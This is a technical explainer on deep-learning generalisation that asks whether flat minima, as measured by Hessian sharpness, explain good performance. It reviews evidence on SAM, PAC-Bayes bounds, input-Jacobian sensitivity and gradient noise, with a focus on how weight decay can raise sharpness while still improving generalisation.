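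They distinguish a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and generalisation are highly correlated, from a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well but sharper ones may too. A low τ counts against only the strong hypothesis, so it is worth plotting sharpness against generalisation as well as calculating τ.

Their ImageNet test used 56 vision transformers with the same architecture, trained with different amounts of weight decay, data augmentation, dropout and random layer-skipping. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss they could find on batches of 256 training images when each weight could change by up to 0.2% of its size. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Across the whole study, sharpness tended to follow training settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalisation in some setups and harmed it in others. In several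 cases, the sharper networks did better on data from a different distribution than the training set.

Confidence might explain this result, because adaptive sharpness also falls towards zero as the logits of a classifier with no training errors grow. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement after dividing each example's logits by their standard deviation across the classes. The correlation remained close to zero or negative, so the overall size of the logits can't fully explain it. This correction is also useful for comparing decay strengths, but only with three or more classes. With two, the difference between the logits always becomes 2 or −2, so the corrected logits show only which class was predicted.

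### The weight norm in the PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory gives a reason why sharpness alone might fail. It bounds the average test loss of a network after adding random noise to its weights. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s. For a loss between 0 and 1 and N training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test loss under noise ≤ training loss under noise + √((K + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N))

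K, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of noisy weights is from one fixed before training. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation s, the first centred on w and the second on zero, then K = ‖w‖²/(2s²). The training loss under noise is about L(w) + ½s²Tr(H). A network therefore needs both low curvature and a small weight norm to get a low bound.

As Cheng and colleagues recount, *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) compared networks trained on true and random labels with different amounts of data. Sharpness alone could not explain the differences in generalisation, but sharpness together with the weight norm could.

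Weight decay can raise curvature and still lower the bound, as the following made-up values for a small network illustrate (N = 50,000, δ = 0.01, s = 0.1).

| Quantity | Without decay | With decay |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0 | 0.005 |
| Hessian trace | 2 | 6 |
| Squared weight norm | 400 | 100 |
| Loss added by noise, ½s²Tr(H) | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Square-root term | 0.447 | 0.224 |
| Bound on test loss | 0.457 | 0.259 |

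The trace triples, which adds 0.02 to the bound, but the smaller norm takes away more than ten times as much.

The noise level s = 0.1 was an arbitrary choice, however, and each network has its own best value. Ignoring the logarithm and a small correction for trying several values, the lowest bound is

L(w) + 3(‖w‖²Tr(H)/(32N))^(1/3)

This gives 0.238 without decay and 0.221 with it, so decay still helps, but only slightly. The comparison now depends on the product of the squared norm and the trace, which is the trace version of spherical sharpness. Decay lowers this product only if it shrinks ‖w‖² by a larger factor than it raises the trace. If the trace had risen to 20 instead of 6, the best bound with decay would be about 0.33, worse than without it, although decay would still have looked better at s = 0.1.

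If decay only shortens scale-invariant weights, the two factors cancel exactly and the best bound stays the same. But the argument doesn't show that every increase in curvature under weight decay is harmless.

For large networks the bound is also far too high to guarantee anything. If a network with ‖w‖² = 400 tolerates noise of only 0.001 per weight, K is 200 million and the bound is about 45, although the loss cannot exceed 1. We can use the bound to help choose what to measure, but not to tell which of two such networks generalises better.

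Jiang and colleagues tested this idea by dividing the weight norm by the size of the worst tolerable change. The average score was 0.398 with the norm and 0.406 without it. Either the norm adds no information, or combining it with sharpness in a fixed formula loses that information.

### Two measures without a formula

Cheng and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing a formula. They compare two networks only if one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity, where complexity might be the weight norm. The theory then predicts that this network has the smaller gap. Their Pareto contradiction rate is the share of such pairs in which it has the larger gap instead:

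contradiction rate = contradictory pairs / comparable pairs

Suppose networks A, B, C and D have (sharpness, weight norm) values of (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 4), and generalisation gaps of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. B and C aren't comparable, because B is flatter but has the larger norm. Of the five remaining pairs, two (B–D and C–D) contradict the prediction, a rate of 40%. Guessing would give about 50%.

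They trained at least 48 networks for each combination of architecture, optimiser and data set, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. They kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left 24 to 58 per combination. They measured the gap in loss and tested each of the 16 pairs of one sharpness measure and one complexity measure, using four measures of each kind.

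The sharpness measures were the trace and largest eigenvalue of the adaptive Hessian, and finite-scale versions of both, which use weight changes of a set size instead of second derivatives. The complexity measures included the weight norm and the function norm. The function norm is the square root of the sum of the squared logits over a fixed set of examples, after subtracting each example's mean logit from its logits. It depends only on the network's outputs, so rescaling the weights doesn't change it if the outputs stay the same.

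The table gives contradiction rates for the trace, with σ = 0.5 for the finite-scale version. The first four networks used CIFAR-10 and the rest CIFAR-100. The two ViTs used AdamW and the others SGD.

| Network | Trace at a point, weight norm | Finite-scale trace, weight norm | Trace at a point, function norm | Finite-scale trace, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
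| VGG13 | 13.4% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 2.8% |
| ResNet18, no normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, no normalisation | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet | 2.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| ViT | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
| WideResNet, no normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| ViT, no normalisation | 24.5% | 39.5% | 16.7% | 12.8% |

For ResNet18 without normalisation, the trace at a point combined with the weight norm did no better than guessing. Replacing that trace with the finite-scale trace cut contradictions from 49.5% to 3.4%. A linear regression on the trace and the weight norm explained 68% of the variation in generalisation gaps with the finite-scale trace, up from 21% with the trace at a point. Switching between the trace and the largest eigenvalue usually mattered much less than switching to a finite scale.

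The choice of sharpness measure mattered less with the function norm in most of these networks. The function norm also produced fewer contradictions than the weight norm when networks from different sources were pooled. Across 152 networks from the four CIFAR-10 architectures, finite-scale trace gave 2.1% contradictions when paired with the function norm and 29.9% when paired with the weight norm.

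The measures clearly fail for WideResNet without normalisation. All 16 pairs of measures ranked at least 27.7% of model pairs wrongly, and the function norm alone ranked 29.1% wrongly. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measures would fix this or a third factor is missing. The ViT without normalisation is a smaller exception, because moving to a finite scale made the result worse when the second measure was the weight norm.

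Low contradiction rates are less impressive than they look, because the method leaves out pairs on which the two measures disagree. If two measures each ranked 80% of pairs correctly and their errors were independent, the contradiction rate would be only about 6%, but 32% of pairs would be left without a prediction. A fair report also gives the share of pairs left out. Leaving out pairs does not fully explain the 3.4% rate for ResNet18, however, since the two measures have separate error rates of 19.1% and 36.4%, which would give a contradiction rate of about 12% if their errors were independent.

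### Why curvature at a point can rank networks backwards

On its own, the adaptive trace at a point often did worse than guessing. It ranked 63.4% of pairs wrongly for ResNet18 without normalisation and 84.8% for the ViT, equivalent to τ of −0.27 and −0.70. The finite-scale trace had error rates of 19.1% and 26.6%, equivalent to τ of 0.62 and 0.47.

Confidence is a plausible explanation for the reversal, because larger logits lower the curvature at the solution but increase the loss on wrong predictions. Suppose two networks misclassify the same 5% of test images, and the wrong class's logit exceeds the correct class's by 5 in one network and by 10 in the other. These errors add about 0.25 to the first network's test loss and 0.50 to the second's. The second network probably has lower curvature at its solution, yet it has a larger gap between training and test loss and the same test accuracy.

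Finite-scale sharpness can instead rise with confidence, as T(0.5) eventually does in the one-weight classifier, and the function norm measures the size of the logits directly. Both could therefore predict the gap in loss well partly because they track confidence. Cheng and colleagues allowed any training loss up to 0.01, so their models could still differ considerably in confidence. Repeating their analysis with the gap in accuracy would show how much of the result remains.

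Weight decay limits a network's confidence, so a rise in the Hessian at the final weights is poor evidence that decay has made generalisation worse. But the study's networks differ in learning rate, batch size and momentum as well as weight decay, so the results can't show whether finite-scale sharpness rises or falls when only λ changes.

### Run the test

A useful population test doesn't need thousands of networks. Four values of λ, three learning rates, three batch sizes and three seeds make 108.

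1. Train every combination, and save a checkpoint at a shared training loss as well as at the end.
2. At both checkpoints, measure the adaptive trace, the finite-scale trace at several values of σ, the weight norm, and the gaps in loss and in accuracy.
3. Compute τ within each group of networks that differ in only one setting. Report the results for λ separately, along with the worst groups.
4. Compute the same scores for λ itself and for the training loss, as baselines.

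The table lists results that should make an experimenter doubt a high correlation.

| Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Pooled τ and τ within groups have opposite signs | A training setting changes both sharpness and the gap |
| Sharpness scores no better than λ when only λ varies | Sharpness may only be recording how strong the decay was |
| The correlation disappears at equal training loss | Some networks had trained further than others |
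| Sharpness predicts the gap in loss but not in accuracy | Sharpness is tracking confidence |
| Only one value of σ works | The experimenter chose σ to fit these networks |

You can check the choice of σ by selecting it on half of the training recipes and scoring it on the other half. All seeds of a recipe should stay in the same half, because otherwise nearly identical networks would appear in both and make the result look more reliable than it is.

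## Lower sharpness directly and see whether generalisation improves

Lowering sharpness directly avoids some of the confounding that affects rankings of trained networks, because the experimenter chooses which networks to make flatter. It still may not isolate sharpness, because every practical way of flattening a minimum also changes the function the network learns, and that change might be what improves generalisation.

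The rescaling of Dinh and colleagues changes sharpness without changing any prediction. Any other method of lowering sharpness may affect accuracy in other ways, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that flatness helps unless larger drops in sharpness come with larger gains across several settings. If sharpness drops and accuracy doesn't improve, either flatness brought no benefit or some other effect of the method cancelled the benefit.

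### How SAM works

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, designed SAM to lower the loss at the worst point within a distance ρ of the weights:

minimise over w: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε), plus λ‖w‖²

The L2 penalty belongs to the method, because their PAC-Bayes bound depends on the weight norm as well as on sharpness.

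Finding the true worst point would take too long, so each update approximates it with two gradients:

1. Compute the gradient g of a batch's loss at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient g′ of the same batch's loss at that point.
4. Go back to w and take the step w ← w − ηg′.

Suppose the loss depends on one weight, w, and has two equally deep minima. Near w = 0 the loss is 50w², with curvature 100, and near w = 3 it is ½(w − 3)², with curvature 1. The highest loss within a distance ρ = 0.1 of the minimum is 0.5 for the first and 0.005 for the second.

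If training starts in the sharp valley at w = 0.02 with η = 0.01, plain gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. SAM computes a gradient of 2, climbs to 0.12, computes a gradient of 12 there and moves the weight to −0.10. The next update climbs to −0.20 and moves the weight to 0.10. After that, the weight alternates between −0.10 and 0.10, where the loss is 0.5. In the flat valley, the same procedure ends up alternating between points about 0.0005 either side of the minimum.

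With one weight, SAM can bounce in the sharp valley forever. In a network, the bouncing can also move the weights along the valley floor towards flatter regions, much as oscillations at the edge of stability do. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) describes this bouncing as a distinctive feature of SAM.

Kaur and colleagues work out that, at a minimum of the loss, SAM's ideal objective is approximately L(w) + ½ρ²λ_max, where λ_max is the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Away from a minimum, the gradient can add as much as ρ‖∇L(w)‖. They point out that the practical algorithm mainly penalises a proxy for this gradient term. A batch's gradient usually isn't zero even where the full training gradient is, so SAM also penalises differences between batch gradients.

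### The evidence for SAM

SAM became the strongest practical argument for flatness because it was derived from that idea and improved networks that were already highly tuned. Foret and colleagues ran each condition five times. SAM needs two gradients per update, so they let the CIFAR networks without it train for up to twice as many epochs and reported the better result from those runs.

| Data and network | Test error without SAM | Test error with SAM |
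|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 200 epochs | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10, 200 epochs | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet with heavy regularisation | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 100 epochs | 22.9% | 22.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152, 400 epochs | 20.9% | 18.4% |
| CIFAR-10 with 40% of training labels randomly changed, ResNet-32 | 31.2% | 6.6% |

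They also measured the Hessian of a WideResNet without batch normalisation. Its largest eigenvalue was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. For ρ = 0.05, that lowers the curvature term ½ρ²λ_max from 0.03 to about 0.001.

These results show that SAM can improve accuracy and lower the largest eigenvalue, but not that lowering the eigenvalue causes the improvement. When several processors share a batch, each can compute its own uphill step from m examples. In one of the paper's own experiments, smaller values of m tended to give better accuracy. This complicates the causal explanation, because a perturbation computed from more examples is closer to the worst direction for the full training loss. Sharpness measured with small m also predicted the generalisation gap better.

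Later work found that SAM has other effects. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) cites a study by Baek and colleagues that links SAM's robustness to wrong labels to its effect on the network Jacobian (the derivatives of the outputs). *Minor First, Major Last* describes evidence that SAM prunes activations and produces low-rank features, which vary along fewer independent directions. SAM also doesn't lower every sharpness measure, and it often raised the ones Mason-Williams and colleagues used in their matched-seed runs.

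### When flatter networks do not improve

Kaur and colleagues tested whether accuracy improves whenever an intervention lowers λ_max. Their main network was a VGG-11 without batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 100 or 5,000. They used the same initial weights in each setting, averaged results over several seeds, and stopped training at 99% training accuracy. For dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, they used a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

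| Change in training | Largest eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batch of 100 | falls | rises |
| Higher learning rate, batch of 5,000 | falls | levels off |
| Learning rate and batch size raised together, batches of 100 to 500 | falls | about the same |
| SAM with larger ρ, batch of 100 | falls | rises |
| SAM with larger ρ, batch of 5,000 | falls | no gain, sometimes a small loss |
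| Dropout probability up to 0.2 | generally falls | rises slightly |
| Much higher dropout probability | falls further | falls |
| Batch normalisation, low learning rate | similar or lower | falls |
| Batch normalisation, high learning rate | similar | rises |

If only batches of 100 had been tested, the learning-rate and SAM results would have looked like good evidence that flatness helps. With batches of 5,000, the same interventions still flattened the network but no longer improved generalisation. There is also no sharpness threshold below which flatness starts to help, since some small-batch and large-batch networks had nearly the same λ_max, but the small-batch ones were clearly more accurate.

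The third row is the hardest to reconcile with λ_max as the cause. The ratio of batch size to learning rate is 20,000 both for a batch of 100 with a learning rate of 0.005 and for a batch of 500 with a learning rate of 0.025. Networks with the same ratio reached similar accuracy, but those with the larger learning rate were flatter. A second architecture, a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, gave the same result.

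SAM's dependence on batch size may come from the slope term. Raising the batch size from 100 to 5,000 raises m, because every example in a batch shares one uphill step in the standard algorithm. It also makes the random part of the gradient about seven times smaller. SAM can still act on curvature, but there is much less variation between batch gradients for it to suppress. If the accuracy gain comes mostly from suppressing that variation, it should shrink with large batches even while λ_max keeps falling, as it did here.

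Large-batch SAM doesn't always fail. In a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, SAM improved accuracy at both batch sizes, though that result comes from a single seed.

Kaur and colleagues computed λ_max on only a subset of the training images, and they note that the trace might behave differently. Stopping at 99% training accuracy makes the fits similar, but it doesn't equalise the cross-entropy loss. These limits are reasons to repeat the experiments with other sharpness measures, but λ_max is still not a sufficient explanation, because the accuracy gains appeared and disappeared while λ_max kept changing in the same direction.

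### When the flattest solution has memorised the data

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked whether the flattest models that fit the training data exactly always generalise. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with squared error on 100 examples. Each input had 30 entries of +1 or −1, and its label was the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

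| Architecture | Do all the flattest exact fits generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | yes | yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | yes, if the training set is varied enough | yes |
| Biases in the first layer | no | no |
| Simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

For the network without biases, they prove that the flattest fit has a small test error once the number of examples grows slightly faster than the number of input entries. The proof shows that a low trace limits the size of the weights, and that networks with small weights can't fit arbitrary patterns. Gradient descent with weight decay also generalised perfectly here, and the network became flatter during training even though weight decay doesn't directly penalise sharpness.

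Adding biases allows a network to memorise. Each training example can have its own hidden unit, with a bias so negative that the unit stays off for every other input. Such a network gets the 100 training examples right and outputs zero for the other billion or so possible inputs.

The memorising network can be as flat as a network that has learned the rule. With the loss ½(f − y)², the trace at an exact fit is the average squared length of the output's gradient. Suppose one hidden unit is active for an example, with output h and outgoing weight v. Counting the bias as an extra input of 1, the squared gradient length is 31v² + h². The product vh must equal the label, which is 1 or −1, so this sum is at least 2√31 ≈ 11.1. Both the memorising network and a four-unit network that computes the correct product for every input can reach this minimum, because the trace depends on how the outputs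 at the training examples respond to weight changes, and the two networks can respond equally strongly there.

Under squared error, SAM with a batch size of one reached a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs. This doesn't show that weight decay made the other solution sharper, because the comparison is with SAM and not with the same training without decay.

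With layer normalisation, memorising and correct solutions can again be equally flat, but this time SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. It still did when Wen and colleagues fixed the norm of the first layer's weights, which stopped SAM from reducing sharpness by enlarging them. Something other than the value of the trace must have led SAM to the correct solution.

The networks are tiny and the data artificial, so the results can't show how often memorising solutions occur in practice. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) shows that the problem also occurs outside neural networks. It constructs smooth convex problems in which one minimum has zero training loss throughout a ball around it but a high test loss, while a sharp minimum generalises as well as possible. It also proves that SAM can converge to a sharp minimum, and that an exact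 version of SAM can find a flat minimum that generalises badly. These are worst cases, but they show that flatness alone doesn't guarantee good generalisation.

### Gadam against SGD

Granziol's comparison of VGG-16 networks trained with Gadam and with SGD gives a natural-looking example of a sharper network that generalises better. The networks' spectral norms differ almost 40-fold with batch normalisation in training mode and 35-fold in evaluation mode; the abstract gives a rounder figure of 30. Training accuracy was similar, at 99.81% for Gadam and 99.64% for SGD.

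Gadam's network was sharper than SGD's but may have had weaker weight decay, so the comparison is not evidence that decay sharpens minima. Gadam's decay coefficient was apparently 0.25 and SGD's 0.0005, but Gadam's step size was 0.0005 and SGD's was 0.1. If Gadam multiplies its coefficient by the step size, as Granziol's search range implies, it shrank the weights by about 0.0125% per step early in training, while SGD with momentum of 0.9 shrank them by about 0.05%.

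Several other differences could account for the sharpness. Under Adam-type methods, the step size doesn't keep the raw eigenvalues near 2/η. With normalisation layers, a weight norm 6.3 times smaller would also produce a 40-fold difference in sharpness. The accuracy gain could come from Gadam's weight averaging, but averaging tends to flatten solutions, so it is a poor explanation for the higher sharpness.

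Granziol and Baskerville (2020) also found, in *A Random Matrix Theory Approach to Damping in Deep Learning*, that adaptive optimisers reached sharper solutions that generalised better. But without weight decay or batch normalisation, their VGG-16 trained with SGD strongly outperformed the one trained with Adam, so the choice of optimiser affects generalisation even without those two factors. The Gadam result is a counterexample to the claim that the flatter of two trained networks generalises better, but testing the effect of weight decay would require running each optimiser with and without it.

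### Whether SGD favours flat minima

The flat-minima account of ordinary training also needs SGD to end in flat regions without help. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that it has no such built-in tendency. At small learning rates, SGD approximately minimises

L(w) + (η/4) × average of ‖∇L_B(w)‖²

where L_B is the loss on a batch. Among solutions with the same training loss, it therefore favours those with small batch gradients. Under squared error, these gradients depend on the response of each output to the weights, multiplied by the noise in that output's labels. The trace adds up the same responses without the noise. The two quantities are proportional if every output is equally noisy, and only then is SGD guaranteed to end at the flattest solution.

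Their exact solution is for deep linear networks. Consider the example of a two-layer network trained to copy two independent inputs, each with variance 1, to separate outputs. If the label noise has standard deviation 1 in both outputs, SGD reaches the lowest possible trace, 8. With standard deviations of 1 and 10, their formula gives a trace of 18.7, and with 1 and 100 it gives about 146. All three networks compute the same function, so they generalise equally well despite differing in sharpness.

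Weight decay should oppose this effect, because it reduces the imbalance between layers that causes the extra sharpness. Xu and colleagues don't include decay in their model, so we don't know how the two effects balance in a real network.

As predicted, more unequal label noise produced sharper solutions in fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks, with both squared error and cross-entropy. In a linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening, as expected if batch noise drives it. This is good evidence that SGD can sharpen a network, but the theory holds only for small learning rates and does not cover the edge of stability.

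Larger steps and stronger noise can favour flatness. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) finds that SGD holds the curvature of batch losses along their own gradients near 2/η, which keeps λ_max of the full loss below that level. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed that training repeatedly escaped sharp valleys before settling, and that stronger noise prolonged this phase. An earlier stability analysis by Wu, Wang and Su, *The alignment property of SGD noise*, shows that under squared error SGD can remain at a minimum only if its sharpness is below a certain limit. SGD can therefore end in flat or sharp regions, depending on the step size, the batch size and the labels.

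### The best case for flatness

Most of these results are compatible with the view that flatter minima generalise better. Lower sharpness could still help in ordinary small-batch training, where SAM has raised accuracy in many architectures, even if sharpness doesn't explain every difference between networks. The failures in Kaur and colleagues' study concern λ_max, and the memorising networks were constructed deliberately, so training may rarely reach them. Raw curvature could also be a poor measure of the property that matters.

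*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proposes a replacement that measures the Hessian H relative to the Fisher matrix G, using the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H. Rescaling the weights changes H and G in the same way, so the eigenvalues don't change. The paper derives an exponential bias of SGD toward solutions that are flat by this measure, and reports that the measure tracks generalisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

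There are two difficulties. The first is that the derived preference gets stronger as the ratio of learning rate to batch size falls, whereas Yang and colleagues found that more noise leads to flatter solutions. The second is that, under squared error and with the usual definition of G, H equals G at every exact fit. All the eigenvalues that can be computed are then 1, so the measure can't rank exact fits. Any differences must come from imperfect fits or from the adjustment that makes G invertible.

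Removing the effect of rescaling doesn't help the trace distinguish the memorising network from the correct one in Wen and colleagues' example either. Both networks already have the layer scales that minimise their traces, and the two minimum traces are equal. Finite-scale sharpness is more promising, given its results in Cheng and colleagues' population of networks, but that evidence is correlational.

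A direct test could start from a shared checkpoint. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) cites evidence that applying SAM late in training can quickly move a network from a sharp minimum to a flat one. This makes it possible to change the final sharpness without changing the early part of training:

1. Train a network with weight decay until it nearly fits the data, and save its weights and optimiser state.
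2. Continue from that checkpoint in three ways: with SGD, with SAM using a small m, and with SAM using a large m. Keep λ, the batch size and the step sizes the same.
3. Tune ρ on validation data so that both SAM runs reach about the same λ_max at the same training loss.
4. Compare test accuracy and test loss, and measure finite-scale sharpness, the weight norm and the average size of the batch gradients.
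5. Repeat from a checkpoint trained without decay, using several seeds.

If both SAM runs improve generalisation equally, lower curvature remains a plausible cause. If only the run with small m improves it, λ_max can't explain the difference, and the batch gradients become the more likely explanation. If the extra sharpness from weight decay harms generalisation, SAM should help the network trained with weight decay more than the one trained without it. An equal gain in both networks would mean that SAM helps for reasons unrelated to the sharpness that weight decay adds.

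## Explain why weight decay helps

If weight decay can improve a network while increasing its Hessian sharpness, the improvement needs an explanation other than flatness. Researchers have looked at how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its input, the gradient noise during training, and the complexity of the function the network learns. They can test each explanation without assuming that flatter minima are better.

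### Sensitivity to the input

The input Jacobian, J_x, holds the derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its input. Its norm is the largest factor by which the network can scale a small change in the input. MacDonald and colleagues argue that flat minima generalise well only when the input Jacobian norm is also small.

The connection runs through the Gauss-Newton matrix JᵀAJ, which supplies most of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. In *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024), the largest eigenvalues of the two matrices stayed within about 10% of each other after the first ten iterations. For one example, JᵀAJ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as

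√A (Σ_l B_l D_l D_lᵀ B_lᵀ) √A

Here D_l is the derivative of layer l's output with respect to that layer's weights, and B_l is the derivative of the network's output with respect to layer l's output. By the chain rule, the input Jacobian J_x equals B₁ times the derivative of the first layer's output with respect to the input. Steep later layers therefore tend to raise both the Hessian and the input Jacobian.

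MacDonald and colleagues treat this link as a working assumption, because the other factors can break it. When they halved the inputs of small fully connected networks, the input Jacobian grew more during training but sharpness grew less, since smaller inputs make D_l smaller. The first layer's response to the input can also break the link, because it affects J_x but is missing from the formula above. In a regression task with Gaussian activation functions, smooth fits had a lower mean Jacobian norm than wiggly fits (84 versus 327) but higher sharpness (about 18,400 versus 13,500). The values varied widely over ten runs, so this is only weak evidence that the smoother fits were sharper.

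The factor A matters most for weight decay under cross-entropy. In the one-weight classifier, the logit for an input x is wx, so its slope in x is w. The table compares this slope with the curvature of the loss.

| λ | Curvature | Slope of the logit | Slope of the probability at the training example | Steepest slope of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.137 | 1.63 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 3.36 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
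| 0.001 | 0.0052 | 5.25 | 0.03 | 1.31 |

Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.01 makes the minimum sharper, with about six times the curvature, but also makes the function smoother, cutting the slope of the logit by 36%.

The fourth column moves in the opposite direction. A confident classifier's probability hardly changes near its training example, but it changes steeply at the decision boundary, x = 0. MacDonald and colleagues saw this in a VGG11 trained without label smoothing, where the input Jacobian of the softmax output eventually collapsed along with the Hessian. Experimenters therefore have to specify whether they use logits or probabilities, and where they measure the Jacobian.

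Their general argument is that decay should lower J_x because a weight matrix's largest singular value cannot exceed its Frobenius norm, so small weights limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. This argument doesn't apply to weights before a normalisation layer, because shrinking them leaves the function, and hence J_x, unchanged. In those layers, decay can lower J_x only by changing the course of training.

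### The generalisation bound

Suppose a network f matches the target function f* exactly on N training examples. A new input close to one of them should get nearly the right output if neither function changes quickly. MacDonald and colleagues turn this into a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − ε:

E‖f(x) − f*(x)‖ ≤ δ · (Λ + maxᵢ [‖J_x(xᵢ)‖ + Vᵢ])

The distance δ is large enough that every possible input lies within δ of some training example. Λ is the steepest slope of the target function, and Vᵢ is the most that the network's input Jacobian varies within δ of example i. The bound contains no Hessian, so a sharp minimum can have a low bound if the network's function is smooth.

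They did not evaluate the bound numerically, but their formula for data spread evenly over a unit cube indicates its rough size. With ten dimensions, 50,000 examples and ε = 0.01, δ is about 1.62. Two probability vectors can be at most 1.41 apart, so the bound is informative only if the terms in brackets add up to less than 0.87. Halving δ would require roughly a thousand times as many examples. Real images vary along fewer directions than they have pixels, which helps, but the bound is more useful as a reason to measure J_x than as a way to predict a particular test error.

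The bound also concerns the distance between outputs and targets, whereas their experiments measure the gap between training and test loss.

### Tests with other regularisers

If a small input Jacobian explains good generalisation, other regularisers should lower it too. MacDonald and colleagues tested this on label smoothing, data augmentation, SAM and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. They used ResNet18 and VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without batch normalisation, and kept weight decay on throughout.

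Increasing the strength of each of the four methods lowered the Jacobian norm at first, but only SAM also lowered the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. The Jacobian norm tracked the generalisation gap more closely than sharpness did. As mixup and augmentation got stronger, the Jacobian norm gradually rose again. The paper attributes this at least partly to measuring the norm on the original images, which make up a smaller share of training as these methods get stronger.

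They also penalised the input Jacobian directly while training with a small learning rate. Both the Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap fell as the penalty increased. This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation, although penalising the derivatives with respect to the weights also lowered both.

The Jacobian did not track the gap in ResNet18 networks trained at a constant learning rate of 0.1, where larger batches lowered the Jacobian norm but widened the gap on both data sets. This did not happen in VGG11. MacDonald and colleagues suggest that the Jacobian varied more between training examples in these ResNets, which would raise Vᵢ. That is possible, but they didn't measure Vᵢ, and without that measurement the theory is consistent with almost any network that has a small Jacobian and a large gap. A first check would be to measure J_x on held-out images and along lines between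 training images.

Differences in confidence can distort comparisons of the input Jacobian, as they can for sharpness measures. Doubling every logit doubles the logits' input Jacobian but leaves accuracy unchanged, so J_x could correlate with the gap in loss without explaining which networks classify better. A stricter test is to rescale the logits of all networks to the same typical size before comparing them. If the explanation is right, decay should still lower J_x, and the networks with lower J_x should have smaller gaps in accuracy.

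### Gradient noise that persists

D'Angelo and colleagues explain the benefit of weight decay by its effect on SGD noise. Without decay, the gradient of every example shrinks as the cross-entropy approaches zero, so the noise disappears. Weight decay with a large learning rate stops the loss from falling that far, so the noise persists.

For a network with a single output h, the gradient of one example's loss is ℓ′∇h, where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss in the output and ∇h is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. The noise is therefore strongest in directions that change the outputs most. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that SGD's average behaviour approaches a stationary point of

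L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + ησ²‖J(w)‖²

where σ is the typical size of ℓ′ and ‖J‖² is the average squared length of ∇h over the training examples. The last term is similar to the penalty on batch gradients that Xu and colleagues derive for small learning rates.

The one-weight classifier shows how strongly λ can affect the last term. At its solution, the size of ℓ′ is λw, which is 0.034 for λ = 0.01 and 0.0053 for λ = 0.001. If a whole data set had slopes of these sizes, ησ² would be about 41 times as large at λ = 0.01 as at λ = 0.001.

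The conjecture is unproven, and its derivation assumes that ℓ′ is about the same for every example. That seems doubtful for a nearly fitted classifier, where a few difficult images can dominate the loss. However, when D'Angelo and colleagues compared the spectrum of the gradient noise with and without this assumption, the two spectra overlapped substantially.

Their J is the derivative with respect to the weights, not the input. In the two-weight network, rescaling the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) leaves the input Jacobian at 1 but raises both ‖J‖² and the Hessian trace about fiftyfold.

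Under squared error, ‖J‖² equals the Hessian trace at an exact fit, so an explanation based on smaller ‖J‖² is also a flatness explanation. Under cross-entropy, the trace also scales with the factor A. If decay halves ‖J‖² and raises A sixfold, the trace triples even though the outputs have become less sensitive to the weights.

*Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* also connects decay to this sensitivity, but through lower sharpness. When a model trained with squared error is close to an exact fit, limiting the Hessian's largest eigenvalue also limits how quickly a gradient step can change the outputs. The paper suggests that this may help feature learning, but its only reported finding on generalisation is that stronger decay did not harm test loss.

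### Learning rate and decay together

D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, using SGD without momentum or data augmentation. To reduce the noise in the final weights, they evaluated a moving average of the weights. These are some of the test errors:

| λ | η = 0.001 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.05 | η = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 25% | 17% | 13% |
| 0.0025 | 30% | 20% | 11% | 11% |
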